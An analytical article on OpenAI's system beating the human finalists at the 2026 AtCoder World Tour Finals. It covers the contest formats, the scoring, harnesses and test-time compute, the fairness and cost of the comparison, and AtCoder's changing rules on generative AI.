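# What OpenAI's 2026 AtCoder victory does and does not show about human programmers

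## The 2026 AtCoder finals and how OpenAI's system won them

Competitive programming is a sport in which people write short programs against the clock. Each problem fully specifies the program's input, required output and time limit. Contestants send their code to a server called the judge, which runs it on test inputs and scores it automatically. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school pupils, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams. The AtCoder World Tour Finals (AWTF), among the most prestigious contests in the sport, are open to anyone who qualifies.

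AtCoder is a Japanese website that hosts programming contests all year round. Its finals take place in Tokyo, with 12 invited contestants in each of two divisions. In the Algorithm division, contestants write programs that must compute exact answers quickly. In the Heuristic division, they work on a single optimisation problem for which finding a perfect answer is impractical, and better solutions score higher. In July 2026 a system from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, took part in both divisions as an exhibition entrant and finished ahead of every human finalist in each.

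### How contestants reach the finals

AtCoder chose the 2026 finalists by their contest results in 2025. The AtCoder Grand Contests counted towards the Algorithm division, and the AtCoder Heuristic Contests counted towards the Heuristic division. The top 30 in each contest earned points on a scale AtCoder calls GP30, which gives 100 points for first place, 75 for second, 60 for third, 26 for tenth and 1 for 30th. Short heuristic contests counted half as much as long ones. AtCoder invited the 12 competitors with the highest totals in each division and paid for their flights and hotels.

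Finalists had to compete on site, so when someone could not come, the invitation went to the next person in the ranking. That seems to have happened in both divisions. AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* includes nobody from fifth or 12th place in the qualifying ranking and goes down to 14th. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* starts at second place and ends at 13th. Each field was therefore very nearly the top 12 of the 2025 season.

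Gennady Korotkevich of Belarus, who competes as tourist, had the top qualifying rank and the highest AtCoder rating in the Algorithm field (the ratings work much like those in chess). Three contestants tied for eighth place, including tour1st of China, who is a different person from tourist. Eleven of the 12 Heuristic finalists came from Japan, and the other, nikaj, came from Georgia. Przemysław Dębiak, the Polish programmer who won the Heuristic division in 2025 as Psyho, was not among them. He followed the 2026 finals as a commentator, and much of the press coverage comes from his posts on X.

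### Exact answers and good-enough answers

A program solves a problem in the Algorithm division only if it gives the right output on every test input within a time limit, typically a few seconds. The difficulty usually comes from the size of the input. For example, a problem far easier than those in the finals might give 200,000 numbers and ask how many pairs have a sum of at most some limit. A program that checks every pair needs about 20 billion steps, which is too slow. A better program sorts the numbers, then moves one marker up from the smallest and another down from the largest, and gets the same count in a few million steps. Both programs are only a few lines long, so the hard part is finding the second method and being sure that it is correct.

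That work can take hours at the finals. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), Dębiak described AtCoder's onsite Algorithm problems as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. Fast typing and a good memory for standard techniques help less here than at many other contests.

In the Heuristic division, contestants try to find better solutions to problems whose optimal solutions are difficult to find (atcoder_official, 2025, *HACK TO THE FUTURE 2026 (AtCoder Heuristic Contest 056) Announcement*, posted by AtCoder on the contest site Codeforces). One example comes from *ALE-Bench*, a test for AI systems that consists of 40 past AtCoder heuristic problems. The program receives a large set of delivery requests on a grid, each with a pickup point and a drop-off point. It must choose a fixed number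 of them and output a route that starts and ends at the depot and visits every pickup before the matching drop-off. The score is the length of the route, and shorter is better.

Any beginner can produce a legal route, but there are far too many to try them all. If the prescribed number of requests is 50, for example, the route has 100 stops. Even after the program has chosen which 50 requests to serve, the number of orders that respect the pickup-first rule is 100! divided by 2^50, or roughly 10^143.

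Problems like this one are usually *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The delivery problem is NP-hard because it includes, as a special case, the travelling salesman problem, a famous NP-hard problem that asks for the shortest tour through a set of points. This is the case in which every pickup is in the same place as its drop-off and the program must serve every request.

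So contestants write programs that search, often using simulated annealing. The program starts from any legal route and repeatedly makes a small random change, such as moving one stop to a different position. It keeps any change that shortens the route, and it keeps a change that lengthens the route by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program lowers as its time runs out. Early on, it accepts many bad changes, which lets it escape from routes that no single small change can improve. Near the end, it accepts almost only improvements.

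The skill is in choosing changes that suit the problem and evaluating each one fast enough to try many millions of them. One 2026 finalist, bowwowforeach, named "simulated annealing speed-up battles" as a favourite kind of problem. Contestants can keep improving their solutions, which is why these contests run long and the lead can change late.

### The 2025 match

The lead did change hands late in the 2025 finals, the first time OpenAI took part. The company sponsored those finals, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* includes its message of support. It also entered a model in a "Humans vs AI" exhibition in the Heuristic division. The contest ran from 9:00 to 19:00 on 16 July 2025 and had one problem, "Group Commands and Wall Planning". The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked for the full ten hours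 without human help and under the same rules as the finalists.

OpenAI's model led for most of the day, but Dębiak overtook it towards the end and it finished second. Dębiak scored about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion, a difference that heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) puts at around 9.5%. These point totals can't be compared with those from other contests, because the author of each heuristic problem chooses its scoring formula.

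Dębiak had once worked at OpenAI and had a long record in competitive programming. The University of Warsaw (2025), where he studied computer science, lists a first place at the 2008 TopCoder Open among his results. After the contest, he wrote, "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)". OpenAI did not name its model, but heise online describes it as comparable to o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

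The Algorithm division had no such match. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete there, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), a newsletter article published the week of the 2026 finals. Meanwhile, AI systems kept improving on heuristic problems. An agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular online contests against 804 people, using about $1,300 of computing.

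### Rules and prizes in 2026

AtCoder made both contests longer for 2026. The Heuristic contest went from ten hours to two days, still with a single problem. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the judge accepted no submissions between 22:00 on the first day and 08:00 on the second. Contestants could use any programming language AtCoder supports and could resubmit without penalty as long as they waited at least five minutes between submissions.

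The ranking shown during the contest was provisional. After time ran out, the judge took each contestant's last submission that compiled and ran it on a larger set of inputs, none of which had counted towards the provisional ranking. These "system tests" are meant to reward programs that work well in general. A contestant who spends two days tuning a program to the provisional inputs may rise in the provisional ranking and then drop in the final one.

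AtCoder lengthened the Algorithm contest from 300 minutes in 2025 to 420 in 2026. The new duration is listed in *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*, AtCoder's page for a parallel contest in which anyone could try the same five problems. Problems A to E were worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, for a maximum of 8,300. In AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm*, the values were 800, 1,000, 1,400, 1,400 and 2,000. A writer known as maroonrk set the problems in both years, so the values give a rough comparison of how hard the writer thought they were. By that measure, two of the 2026 problems were harder than any from 2025.

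A contestant in this division learns the judge's verdict during the contest and can try again after a failure. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* ranks contestants by total points and breaks ties in favor of the smaller penalty, which is the time taken to reach the current score plus five minutes for every incorrect attempt. Someone who reaches a final score after 200 minutes with three wrong attempts has a penalty of 215 minutes. Wrong attempts never reduce points, so even many of them won't lower the rank of a contestant who is far ahead on points.

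First prize in each division was 1,000,000 yen, twice the 2025 amount, with 300,000 for second place and 100,000 for third. The Humanity Prevails Award, whose name recalls Dębiak's post from the year before, offered another 600,000 yen to a contestant who both took first place and beat the AI, for a total of 1.6 million yen. OpenAI was again both a sponsor and an entrant, this time in both divisions.

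### The Heuristic contest, 7 and 8 July

Understanding AI reports that the Heuristic contest ended on a Wednesday night and that the Algorithm contest took place the next day. That puts the Heuristic contest on 7 and 8 July 2026 and the Algorithm contest on 9 July.

According to the same article, the organisers had picked a problem designed to help humans succeed. The new two-day format also seemed to favour humans. In 2025 the model had been strong early and Dębiak had caught it late, so if that pattern held, the format should have given people more time to catch up.

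The human finalists did not catch up. OpenAI's system won, and Dębiak wrote that it had "completely demolished" them. Understanding AI calls the size of the margin hard to quantify, but includes Dębiak's guess that the humans would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. He stressed that this is difficult to predict. It is only one expert's guess, but he had won this division a year earlier against an earlier OpenAI model.

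### The Algorithm contest, 9 July

The next day's contest was closer for a while. OpenAI's system quickly solved problems A, B and C for 3,300 points, apparently within the first hour. Two hours in, it had made several unsuccessful attempts at both D and E, and none of the human finalists had solved more than one problem.

Dębiak considered D and E unusually hard even for AtCoder. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said on the contest's livestream that he had expected the system to solve everything, but that these two problems were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. When the team tested the system on earlier contests, it typically finished the whole set in under an hour.

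After about three hours the system solved D, which took it to 5,800 points. It solved E last, shortly after Minaiev had left the stream. Its final score was 8,300, the maximum.

The best human score was 4,300, by tour1st. The Decoder reports that none of the 12 human finalists solved C, which the system had solved early, or E. Under the published point values, only A, B and D add up to 4,300, so tour1st must have solved D, one of the two problems that held up the system for hours. With only its first three problems solved, the system would have had 3,300 points and finished behind tour1st. Solving D put it ahead. Its failed attempts on D and E did not affect its ranking, because penalties only break ties.

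Dębiak noted that the system failed at problem D for a couple of hours before solving it. In his view, AI systems had until then either found a correct solution quickly or been completely helpless.

### What the system consisted of

Minaiev described the system on the same livestream. It was a model, he said, with a small harness to scale compute at test time.

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It can't compile a program, run it or send it to a judge, so the software around the model, called a harness, does those jobs. In a contest, the harness can give the model the problem statement, run the code it writes, return any errors or wrong outputs for another try, and choose what to submit.

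Small differences in a harness can have large effects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), from the end of the same month, concerns a set of puzzle games on which the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored surprisingly low. After OpenAI switched to a harness that retained the model's earlier reasoning and condensed the record when it grew too long, the same model's score tripled. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

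Test-time compute is the computing power a system uses while it works on a problem, as opposed to during training. The simplest way to use more of it is to write many candidate programs and pick the best. A few years earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaCode systems generated up to a million candidates per problem and submitted ten. Newer systems rely more on the model's own judgment. For the 2025 ICPC finals, two models wrote solutions and one of them selected which to submit, according to a description by OpenAI that the developer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog.

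A system can also use the extra computing to repair its own work. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports the gains from training and test-time compute separately. Its method, GenCorrect, is a loop in which the model generates a varied set of solutions, the system evaluates them, and the model uses the results to refine them. A small language model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, initially scored 130 points on the problems of the 2025 IOI. Further training on contest problems raised its score to 291, and GenCorrect then raised it to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. The 177-point gain from GenCorrect was slightly larger than the 161-point gain from training, and it came entirely from having the trained model work longer and check its solutions.

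OpenAI's harness may have worked quite differently. In The Decoder's account, Minaiev does not say how many attempts it ran in parallel or how much computing it used. His remarks do show that the system did more than run a model once, and its repeated attempts at D and E are consistent with that.

He said the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was due to release to paying customers that same Thursday. The system had no internet access during the contest, so it could not look up solutions or similar problems. Minaiev said OpenAI could not have solved most of the five problems six months earlier, which dates most of the improvement on problems of this kind to the first half of 2026.

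## What it means to say the system beat every human

When people say that OpenAI's system beat every human, they may mean only that it outscored the 12 finalists in each division, or they may mean that it would outscore any human under the same rules, that it can solve problems no human can solve, or that it is more efficient than humans. The final standings show that it outscored the finalists, but the other claims need evidence beyond the standings.

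Showing that no human could have won would require knowing that the best people competed and that the system would win again on other problems. The fields were strong but incomplete. A great programmer who sat out AtCoder's 2025 season could not qualify, and Dębiak watched but did not compete. In the Algorithm division, though, the system scored the maximum of 8,300, so a human could have finished above it only by solving all five problems with a smaller time penalty. Anyone could try to do that in AtCoder's parallel open contest. The best finalist left two problems unsolved, so a human would have to be far better than all 12 finalists to win.

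A contest problem is normally one that a human has already solved. The judge needs a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, so the problem's writer usually has a working solution before the contest begins. Here the writer, maroonrk, presumably had solutions to C and E, the two problems that no finalist solved. Writers have an advantage, since they can start from a clever idea and build a problem around it. The finalists had to find the solutions themselves, with seven hours for all five problems.

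### Reading the Algorithm scores

People online described the system's 8,300 points against tour1st's 4,300 as a 93% lead. The arithmetic is right, but the figure depends on how many points the organisers gave each problem. The system and tour1st both solved A, B and D, and only the system solved C and E. The lead is therefore the value of C and E divided by the value of A, B and D:

(1,500 + 2,500) / (900 + 900 + 2,500) = 4,000 / 4,300 ≈ 93%

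If all five problems had been worth the same number of points, the lead would have been 67%. With the point values from the 2025 finals, it would have been 106% (3,400 / 3,200). The programs would have been the same in every case, so none of these percentages measures how much better the system is at programming.

Because the system solved every problem, we can't tell from its maximum score whether it would have solved a harder sixth one, and the gap in ability may be larger than the gap in points. But the 4,000-point margin makes the win look safer than it was, since the system could not have finished first without solving D or E. Another run on the same problems might have ended differently.

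Which problems were solved is more informative than how many. The system quickly solved C, which none of the 12 finalists solved, but struggled for hours with D, which tour1st solved. So the problems that are hardest for human experts may not be the hardest for the system.

Some of this may come from contest strategy. D was worth 1,000 points more than C, so a finalist with time for one more problem had a good reason to choose D, and some may hardly have tried C. But anyone who saw a way to solve C would have taken the 1,500 points. The system's progress also matched the point values better than the finalists' did. maroonrk had rated C well below D and E, and the system had much less trouble with C than with the other two.

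The same mismatch appeared at the 2025 ICPC finals, where Google entered Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), it solved 10 of the 12 problems, including Problem C, which no university team solved. The best team solved 11, which must have been every problem except C, including the two Gemini missed. An AI system can thus solve a problem that no human contestant solved and still miss problems that some of them did solve. Its total score is a poor guide to which problems it will solve.

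### Days instead of points

Ratios are even harder to interpret in the Heuristic division, where each problem has its own scoring formula. Suppose one program finds a delivery route of length 100 and another finds a route of length 50. If the score is 1,000 minus the length, the programs get 900 and 950 points, and the better one leads by about 6%. If the score is 10,000 divided by the length, the same routes get 100 and 200 points, and the better program leads by 100%.

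Dębiak's 9.5% lead over OpenAI's model in 2025 does not alone show whether the model was ten minutes or ten hours of work behind. Improvements usually get harder to find as a solution approaches the best possible one, so the last 1% can take longer than everything before it.

Time is a better measure of the gap. In 2026, Dębiak guessed that humans needed at least a few more days to match the system. The contest lasted two days, so by his estimate the finalists would have needed more than twice as long as they had.

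His guess also implies that the finalists could eventually have matched the system's solution. If he is right, the system was much faster than they were, but its solution was not beyond human ability. His uncertainty about the number is understandable, because finalists who were missing one key idea might have found it in an afternoon or spent a week tuning the wrong program.

### Whether the match was fair

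A finalist can think hard about only one problem at a time, while a company can run many copies of a model at once. The Decoder gives no figure for the computing that OpenAI's system used, but other developers have published theirs, and the numbers can be large. For the 2026 IOI, where pupils had five hours for three problems, Ginsburg's team at the chip maker Nvidia used up to 760 of the company's GB300 processors. Its system wrote 200 candidate programs per problem in each of four rounds and 1,000 in a fifth, for a total of 1,800 per problem, of which it could submit 50.

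The Nvidia paper acknowledges that resources were unequal and describes a contest between whole systems under the same limits on time and submissions. That is probably the right way to see the AtCoder match too. Everyone had the same clock and the same judge, so the match was fair in that sense, but it can't show whether the model thinks better than a finalist for a given amount of effort.

However, running many attempts at once does not by itself explain the result. The 12 finalists also made parallel attempts, and all their solved problems combined would be worth only 4,300 points, because none of them solved C or E. They weren't sharing ideas, and 12 is far fewer than 1,800, but the comparison gives some idea of how hard C and E were.

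Results on the 2025 IOI problems are also direct evidence that running many attempts in parallel can help a strong model win but can't make a weak one a finalist. Ginsburg's team gave its small model 200 attempts before any contest training and kept the best result on each part of each problem, for a total of 272 points. After training, the model averaged 291 points with a single attempt and scored 461 with 200.

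The rules on wrong submissions did not favor the system. It made several on D and E without lowering its rank, but the finalists were allowed to do the same. A rejected program also reveals little, because the judge in the Algorithm division gives no partial credit. A contestant who fails learns that something is wrong but not which idea is missing. Retrying helps much less there than at the IOI, where pupils get points for solving restricted versions of a problem and can see which ones they have passed.

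Fatigue is a real difference between the human finalists and the system. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* reports that Dębiak called himself "completely exhausted" and "barely alive" after ten hours in 2025. The 2026 Heuristic contest had an overnight break, but the system could have kept searching through the night unless OpenAI paused it. Still, fatigue can't explain the system's early lead in the Algorithm contest, when the finalists were fresh.

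OpenAI sponsored the event it won, but the evidence suggests that it got neither favourable rules nor an early look at the problems. It lost the 2025 finals, which it also sponsored. Understanding AI reports that in 2026 the organisers chose a Heuristic problem designed to help humans, and that AtCoder offered a bonus to anyone who won the contest and beat the AI. OpenAI's system also failed at problems D and E for hours, which would be unlikely if it had seen them in advance.

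OpenAI could choose when to compete, an advantage that finalists lack. It stayed out of the Algorithm division in 2025, when its models were not good enough, and entered a year later with a system that Minaiev expected to solve everything. The public record of contest results therefore probably makes AI systems look better than they would if every system had entered every contest.

The remaining concern is that the Heuristic division used a single problem. The final tests use many inputs, so luck with the inputs matters little, but a different problem might have suited the finalists better. The organisers tried to pick one that favoured humans. This only partly addresses the concern, because experts can misjudge what is difficult for AI systems, as the writer of another AtCoder problem had discovered seven months earlier.

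### Results from other contests

That problem was the subject of AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour online contest on 14 December 2025. Contestants had to plan production with machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on up a hierarchy. They could upgrade a machine at each of 500 steps. Early upgrades paid off many times over, but only if enough time was left to use them.

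Sakana AI entered ALE-Agent, a system that used two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It made its first submission two hours into the contest and immediately took first place in the provisional ranking. It then traded places with the contestant yosupo, retook the lead after about two and a half hours, and finished ahead of all 804 human participants.

Its program first built a plan with a greedy method, choosing whatever looked best at each step. It assigned some value to machines that were not yet running, so that the method would not ignore investments with delayed returns. It then improved the plan by simulated annealing. It changed single steps, and sometimes discarded a large part of the plan and rebuilt it, which let it switch to a different overall strategy.

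Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models because he thought a high score would require insight from experiments. He told Sakana AI that he was stunned by the result and that the agent had found a clever form of annealing he had not anticipated. He still thought humans had done better on the greedy part. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, noted that yosupo's program also made large changes to the plan at once, so a human contestant had a similar idea during the same four hours.

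ALE-Agent won a contest without being the best heuristic programmer in the world. Its results over all the contests it had entered corresponded to a rating of 2592, or 66th place among active users. A system can win on a problem that suits it and usually finish lower, so its result on a single Heuristic problem is weak evidence of how it will do on the next one. OpenAI's win is stronger evidence if Dębiak's estimate of the margin is anywhere near right, because its system was then days ahead, while ALE-Agent was in a close race with its runner-up.

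The 2025 ICPC finals tested OpenAI's system on a broader range of problems. University teams of three, each sharing one computer, had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system received the same problem PDF and sent its programs to an official judge. It could run code but had no internet access. It solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. Its first answer was correct on 11, according to a statement from OpenAI that Willison (2025) reproduces, and it solved the hardest on its ninth submission. The eight failed submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes to a human team's time, but the ICPC uses time only to rank teams that solved the same number of problems, so the system would still have come first.

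Google's system competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the teams. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the system solved ten problems in a combined time of 677 minutes, which would have placed it second among the universities. Two companies' systems performed near the top of the same contest, so an accident in one company's run is unlikely to explain the results.

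Some commenters on a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings still had doubts about what the ICPC result meant. One wondered what the organisers' oversight of OpenAI had involved, and another suggested that ICPC problems are of a kind that suits AI. AtCoder's Algorithm problems were a good test of that suggestion because they demand more thought and less routine coding, and the 2026 result counts against it. AtCoder's finalists are also stronger competitors, since they don't have to be students.

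The third contest is the 2026 IOI, held in Tashkent in August. Xu Qiwen of China had the highest human score, 498.27 out of 600, in a field of nearly 400 pupils, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Nvidia's system scored 535.4. Ginsburg's team ran it during the competition, before the problems became public, under the pupils' limits of two five-hour sessions, no internet, and at most 50 submissions per problem. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it.

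This margin was small enough for luck to matter. The team later ran a more general version of its method on the same problems five times. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the weakest run would have finished just behind Xu. Human scores vary too. Xu said that the first day had not gone well and that winning took a comeback on the second. On this evidence, Nvidia's system would usually have beaten the best pupil of 2026.

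By the autumn, strong results were much harder to explain by luck. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) tests public models on 18 problems from three years of the International Olympiad in Informatics. Each model works inside a general-purpose coding agent without internet access. It never sees the official tests and can't submit anything during the attempt, so it must decide when its program is good enough. On 29 October 2026, two models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had perfect scores, including on the 2026 problems, which appeared after the developers had trained the models.

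OpenAI's record at the IOI shows how quickly this changed. In 2024 its system landed in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal. In 2025 it ranked sixth against 330 human contestants, The Decoder reports. Several companies' systems climbed steadily through different contests and then passed the best humans within about a year, which suggests that the AtCoder victory was not a fluke.

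This evidence makes it very likely that no human would now reliably beat the best systems under contest rules. It doesn't give a probability that the AtCoder system would have won a rematch in July, since the system competed only once in each division. Understanding AI judged at the time that the 2026 finals were probably the last realistic chance for a human to win such a contest against top AI, and the results since then support that judgment.

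### What a win costs

A system can be better than humans under contest rules and still use far more resources. Whether it is more efficient depends on whether one counts time, money or energy. OpenAI's system was clearly more time-efficient than the finalists, but comparing money or energy use at the AtCoder finals is impossible without a figure for the computing it used.

Sakana AI reported that ALE-Agent, which won its four-hour contest, cost roughly $1,300 to run, including about $1,000 in model fees. The agent called its two models 4,773 times, or about 20 times a minute. The total works out to about $325 per hour, which is more than most programmers earn.

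The cost of solving IOI problems has dropped sharply. Nvidia's run in August would have taken 7,600 processor-hours if all 760 processors had been busy through both sessions. In Vals AI's October tests, Gemini 4 Argon averaged $5.31 and 24 minutes per problem. At that rate, a perfect score on one year's six problems costs about $32, less than the pay for ten hours of minimum-wage work in any rich country. GPT-6 Astra cost slightly more, at $6.50 per problem, and used under a million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on each. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the week of the AtCoder finals, used 4.5 million tokens per problem and scored 91%.

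So public models now solve IOI-level problems better and more cheaply than people do. These prices leave out the cost of training the models, which developers spread over all their customers, and they aren't a measure of energy use. AtCoder's hardest problems probably cost more to solve. Even so, a contest result that needs a large computing budget may need very little of it a few months later, so the argument that AI wins only by spending more is unlikely to hold for long.

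### Why persistence matters

The system's slow success on problem D broke the pattern Dębiak had seen in earlier AI systems, which either succeeded quickly or not at all. To see what changed, suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 50%, four attempts give a 94% chance, so the system will probably solve the problem almost at once. If p is zero, no number of attempts will help. Extra hours make a difference only when p is low but above zero. With p at 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Dębiak's description implies that for earlier systems, p was either high or close to zero on nearly every problem.

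The attempts may not be independent. A system can learn from a failed program, rule out an approach and start the next attempt with better odds. An observer couldn't distinguish this from repeated luck, because both look like hours of failure and then a success. OpenAI has not said which happened on problem D.

Ginsburg's experiments show how much the judge's feedback can matter. On the 2025 IOI, where programs can earn partial scores, the larger of the team's two models averaged 343.9 points after one round of attempts and 502.0 after five. Part of that gain came from having more candidates. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where a program either passes or fails, the same model rose from 9.0 solved problems to 9.6 after two rounds and gained nothing from three more. OpenAI's system faced the same all-or-nothing judging at AtCoder on harder problems, but it kept solving more of them as it spent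 more hours.

This matters outside contests because first attempts at hard tasks rarely succeed. If an assistant can go from failure to success over several hours, its user can leave it to work on a hard bug overnight. With an assistant that either finishes in minutes or never does, a person has to do all the remaining tasks, and paying for more computing is pointless. An early failure is also weaker evidence that a task is beyond an assistant that can improve over hours. Two hours into the Algorithm contest, a reasonable observer could have concluded that the system would never solve D or E.

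Long effort helps only if the system can detect that its current answer is wrong. At AtCoder, the judge provided that information. The models that scored full marks in Vals AI's evaluation had no judge, but they had an exact statement of what each program must do, so they could write their own tests to check their work.

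## How finalists, organisers and other contest programmers reacted

When Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's model in 2025, he expected humans to lose before long and thought he might be the last to win. A year later, he echoed his victory post, writing that humanity "has not prevailed".

*AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'* (홍, 2026), a profile in the Korean newspaper Financial News, describes the caution of the programmer who beat the AI. After his win, he wrote that it was hard to draw firm conclusions from a single contest, and that one of the AI's strengths was its ability to try many changes at once.

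Dębiak also chose his winning method in 2025 to suit how much code he could write in the time allowed, a limit that matters less to a system that can write a complicated program in minutes. The problem was to move robots across a grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible. A program could move robots in groups and add walls beforehand to steer them. Dębiak judged that he couldn't implement a full design of groups, routes and walls in ten hours. So he put the robots in one group, moved it along a fixed route, let the program vary the walls, and then moved the robots that hadn't reached their destinations one by one. He likes simple methods because he can test them quickly and loses little time if they turn out to be wrong.

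Dębiak isn't a typical contestant. He helped OpenAI build OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. After his win, he told the Polish news agency PAP that people should concentrate on using AI wisely instead of trying to stop it. He didn't compete in 2026.

The 24 people who did compete left far less on record. The Decoder relays comments from Dębiak and from OpenAI's Borys Minaiev, but none from a finalist. The press doesn't seem to have reported any public comment about the system's win from tour1st, who had the best human score in the Algorithm division. There also seem to be no press reports of comments from maroonrk, who wrote the Algorithm problems, or from AtCoder's founder, Naohiro Takahashi, known as chokudai. Nearly all the Heuristic finalists were Japanese, and foreign reporters could easily have missed remarks in Japanese. So the available comments don't show how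 the finalists felt about the result.

### OpenAI's commentator and the organisers' awards

Minaiev won the 2015 ICPC finals on the same university team as Gennady Korotkevich, one of the Algorithm finalists. During the livestream, Minaiev called the result fairly unexpected, referring to the system's long struggle with problems D and E.

At the award ceremony, AtCoder's organisers jokingly gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards for its performances in the two divisions, Understanding AI reports. The name is a play on the Humanity Prevails Award, a bonus that nobody could claim in either division, so 1.2 million yen went unspent.

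The finals still had human champions, because AtCoder seems to have left the AI out of the official placings. It offered the bonus to a participant who "defeats the AI and achieves first place". The first condition would be redundant if the AI were ranked, because anyone in first place would already have beaten it. On that reading, tour1st won the Algorithm division, although The Decoder includes the AI, an exhibition entrant, and lists tour1st as runner-up.

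### What Codeforces users had expected

Codeforces is the largest contest site, and its users had argued about AI well before the 2026 finals. One thread, which jonathanirvings started in September 2025, followed the news that systems from OpenAI and Google had done so well at the ICPC finals. A commenter offered to bet $100 that within a year AI would beat Korotkevich in three out of ten of the site's top-division rounds. Other users voted the comment down to −14. (The stake was in cryptocurrency, which may explain some of the votes.)

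Irritated comments scored higher. One that conceded AI could do competitive programming, but told the companies to get out of it, scored +67. Another, at +45, doubted that the experimental model OpenAI had described existed. One user suggested that if the companies were so excited about the sport, they should bring back Code Jam, the contest Google ended in 2023.

Ten months after that thread, OpenAI's system outscored Korotkevich and 11 other finalists in Tokyo. The result makes the offer to bet look less foolish than the votes suggested, though it doesn't settle the bet, which was about a series of ordinary rounds. The thread shows only what people thought before the contest, and some of the doubters may have changed their minds since.

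### AtCoder's changing rules

AtCoder's views are easier to trace, because the company has had to keep rewriting its rules for human contestants. It runs three series of online contests with exact answers, called Beginner, Regular and Grand. AtCoder tightened its ban on generative AI in the Beginner and Regular contests in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024). It said that AI was not yet significantly affecting ratings overall, but that many users were unhappy and the competition had become much less enjoyable.

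AtCoder left the Grand Contests open to AI and planned to set only problems that AI couldn't solve. It also allowed AI in the stronger division of the Regular Contests, but stopped when AI could solve a significant portion of that division's easier problems, according to its *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1*.

The plan for the Grand Contests failed on 28 September 2025, when an AI solved problem C of Grand Contest 073, the third of four problems, worth 1,400 points. maroonrk, who had written the problem, apologised in an update to the contest announcement on Codeforces (AtCoder, 2025). maroonrk explained that using AI was legal, but only because the organisers had assumed they would not set problems that AI could solve alone. As far as maroonrk knew, only paid AI plans could solve this one, which made matters worse because contestants could in effect buy 1,400 points.

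AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) extended the ban on AI use to the Grand Contests, with rules dated 3 October, five days after the contest. Grand Contests select the Algorithm finalists, so for most of the 2025 season the rules allowed people to use AI to qualify for a match against AI.

Under the AtCoder rules of October 2025, contestants may not ask a chatbot to summarise a problem, diagnose a bug or convert a program from Python to C++. They must also turn off AI code completion, which suggests the next few lines as they type. They may use a chatbot to translate the problem statement, but only with a prompt that AtCoder supplies. They may search the web, though they should avoid looking at AI-written overviews, and they may use code that an AI wrote before the contest began.

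AtCoder was at first more welcoming of AI in its heuristic contests. In June 2025, its *Generative AI Usage Rules* (2025) described chatbots as tools that support creativity and trial and error. Contestants could ask them for ideas and code, but could not set up a program that repeatedly asked an AI to improve a solution based on its score, because AtCoder wanted humans to keep doing the experimenting.

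By the summer of 2026 that distinction no longer worked. AtCoder had confirmed that some of the latest chat services, given only a standard prompt, might on their own write a program, run it on test cases and improve it several times. Someone who asked for one program could start a prohibited loop without knowing it. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) at first proposed a ban in short heuristic contests but allowed ordinary chat services in long ones, since users can't easily tell what those services do internally. On 30 July AtCoder crossed out that permission and asked contestants about splitting the long contests into two divisions.

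The ban for short contests took effect on 29 August, seven weeks after the finals. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) explained that AI could now develop ideas, write the code and improve it from the results, given only the problem statement. AtCoder was also concerned that contestants who paid for more expensive plans would get better models, longer reasoning and more trials. These reasons concern products that any contestant could buy, so AtCoder would probably have needed the ban even if OpenAI had never entered.

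| AtCoder contest | Chatbots and agents | AI code completion |
|---|---|---|
| Online algorithm contests | Only to translate the problem | No |
| Short heuristic contests | Only to translate the problem or AtCoder's tools | Yes, from three approved products |
| Long heuristic contests | Yes, without scripted mass trial and error; Human Only and With AI divisions planned | Yes |
| Onsite finals | Ban or tight limits under consideration | Undecided |

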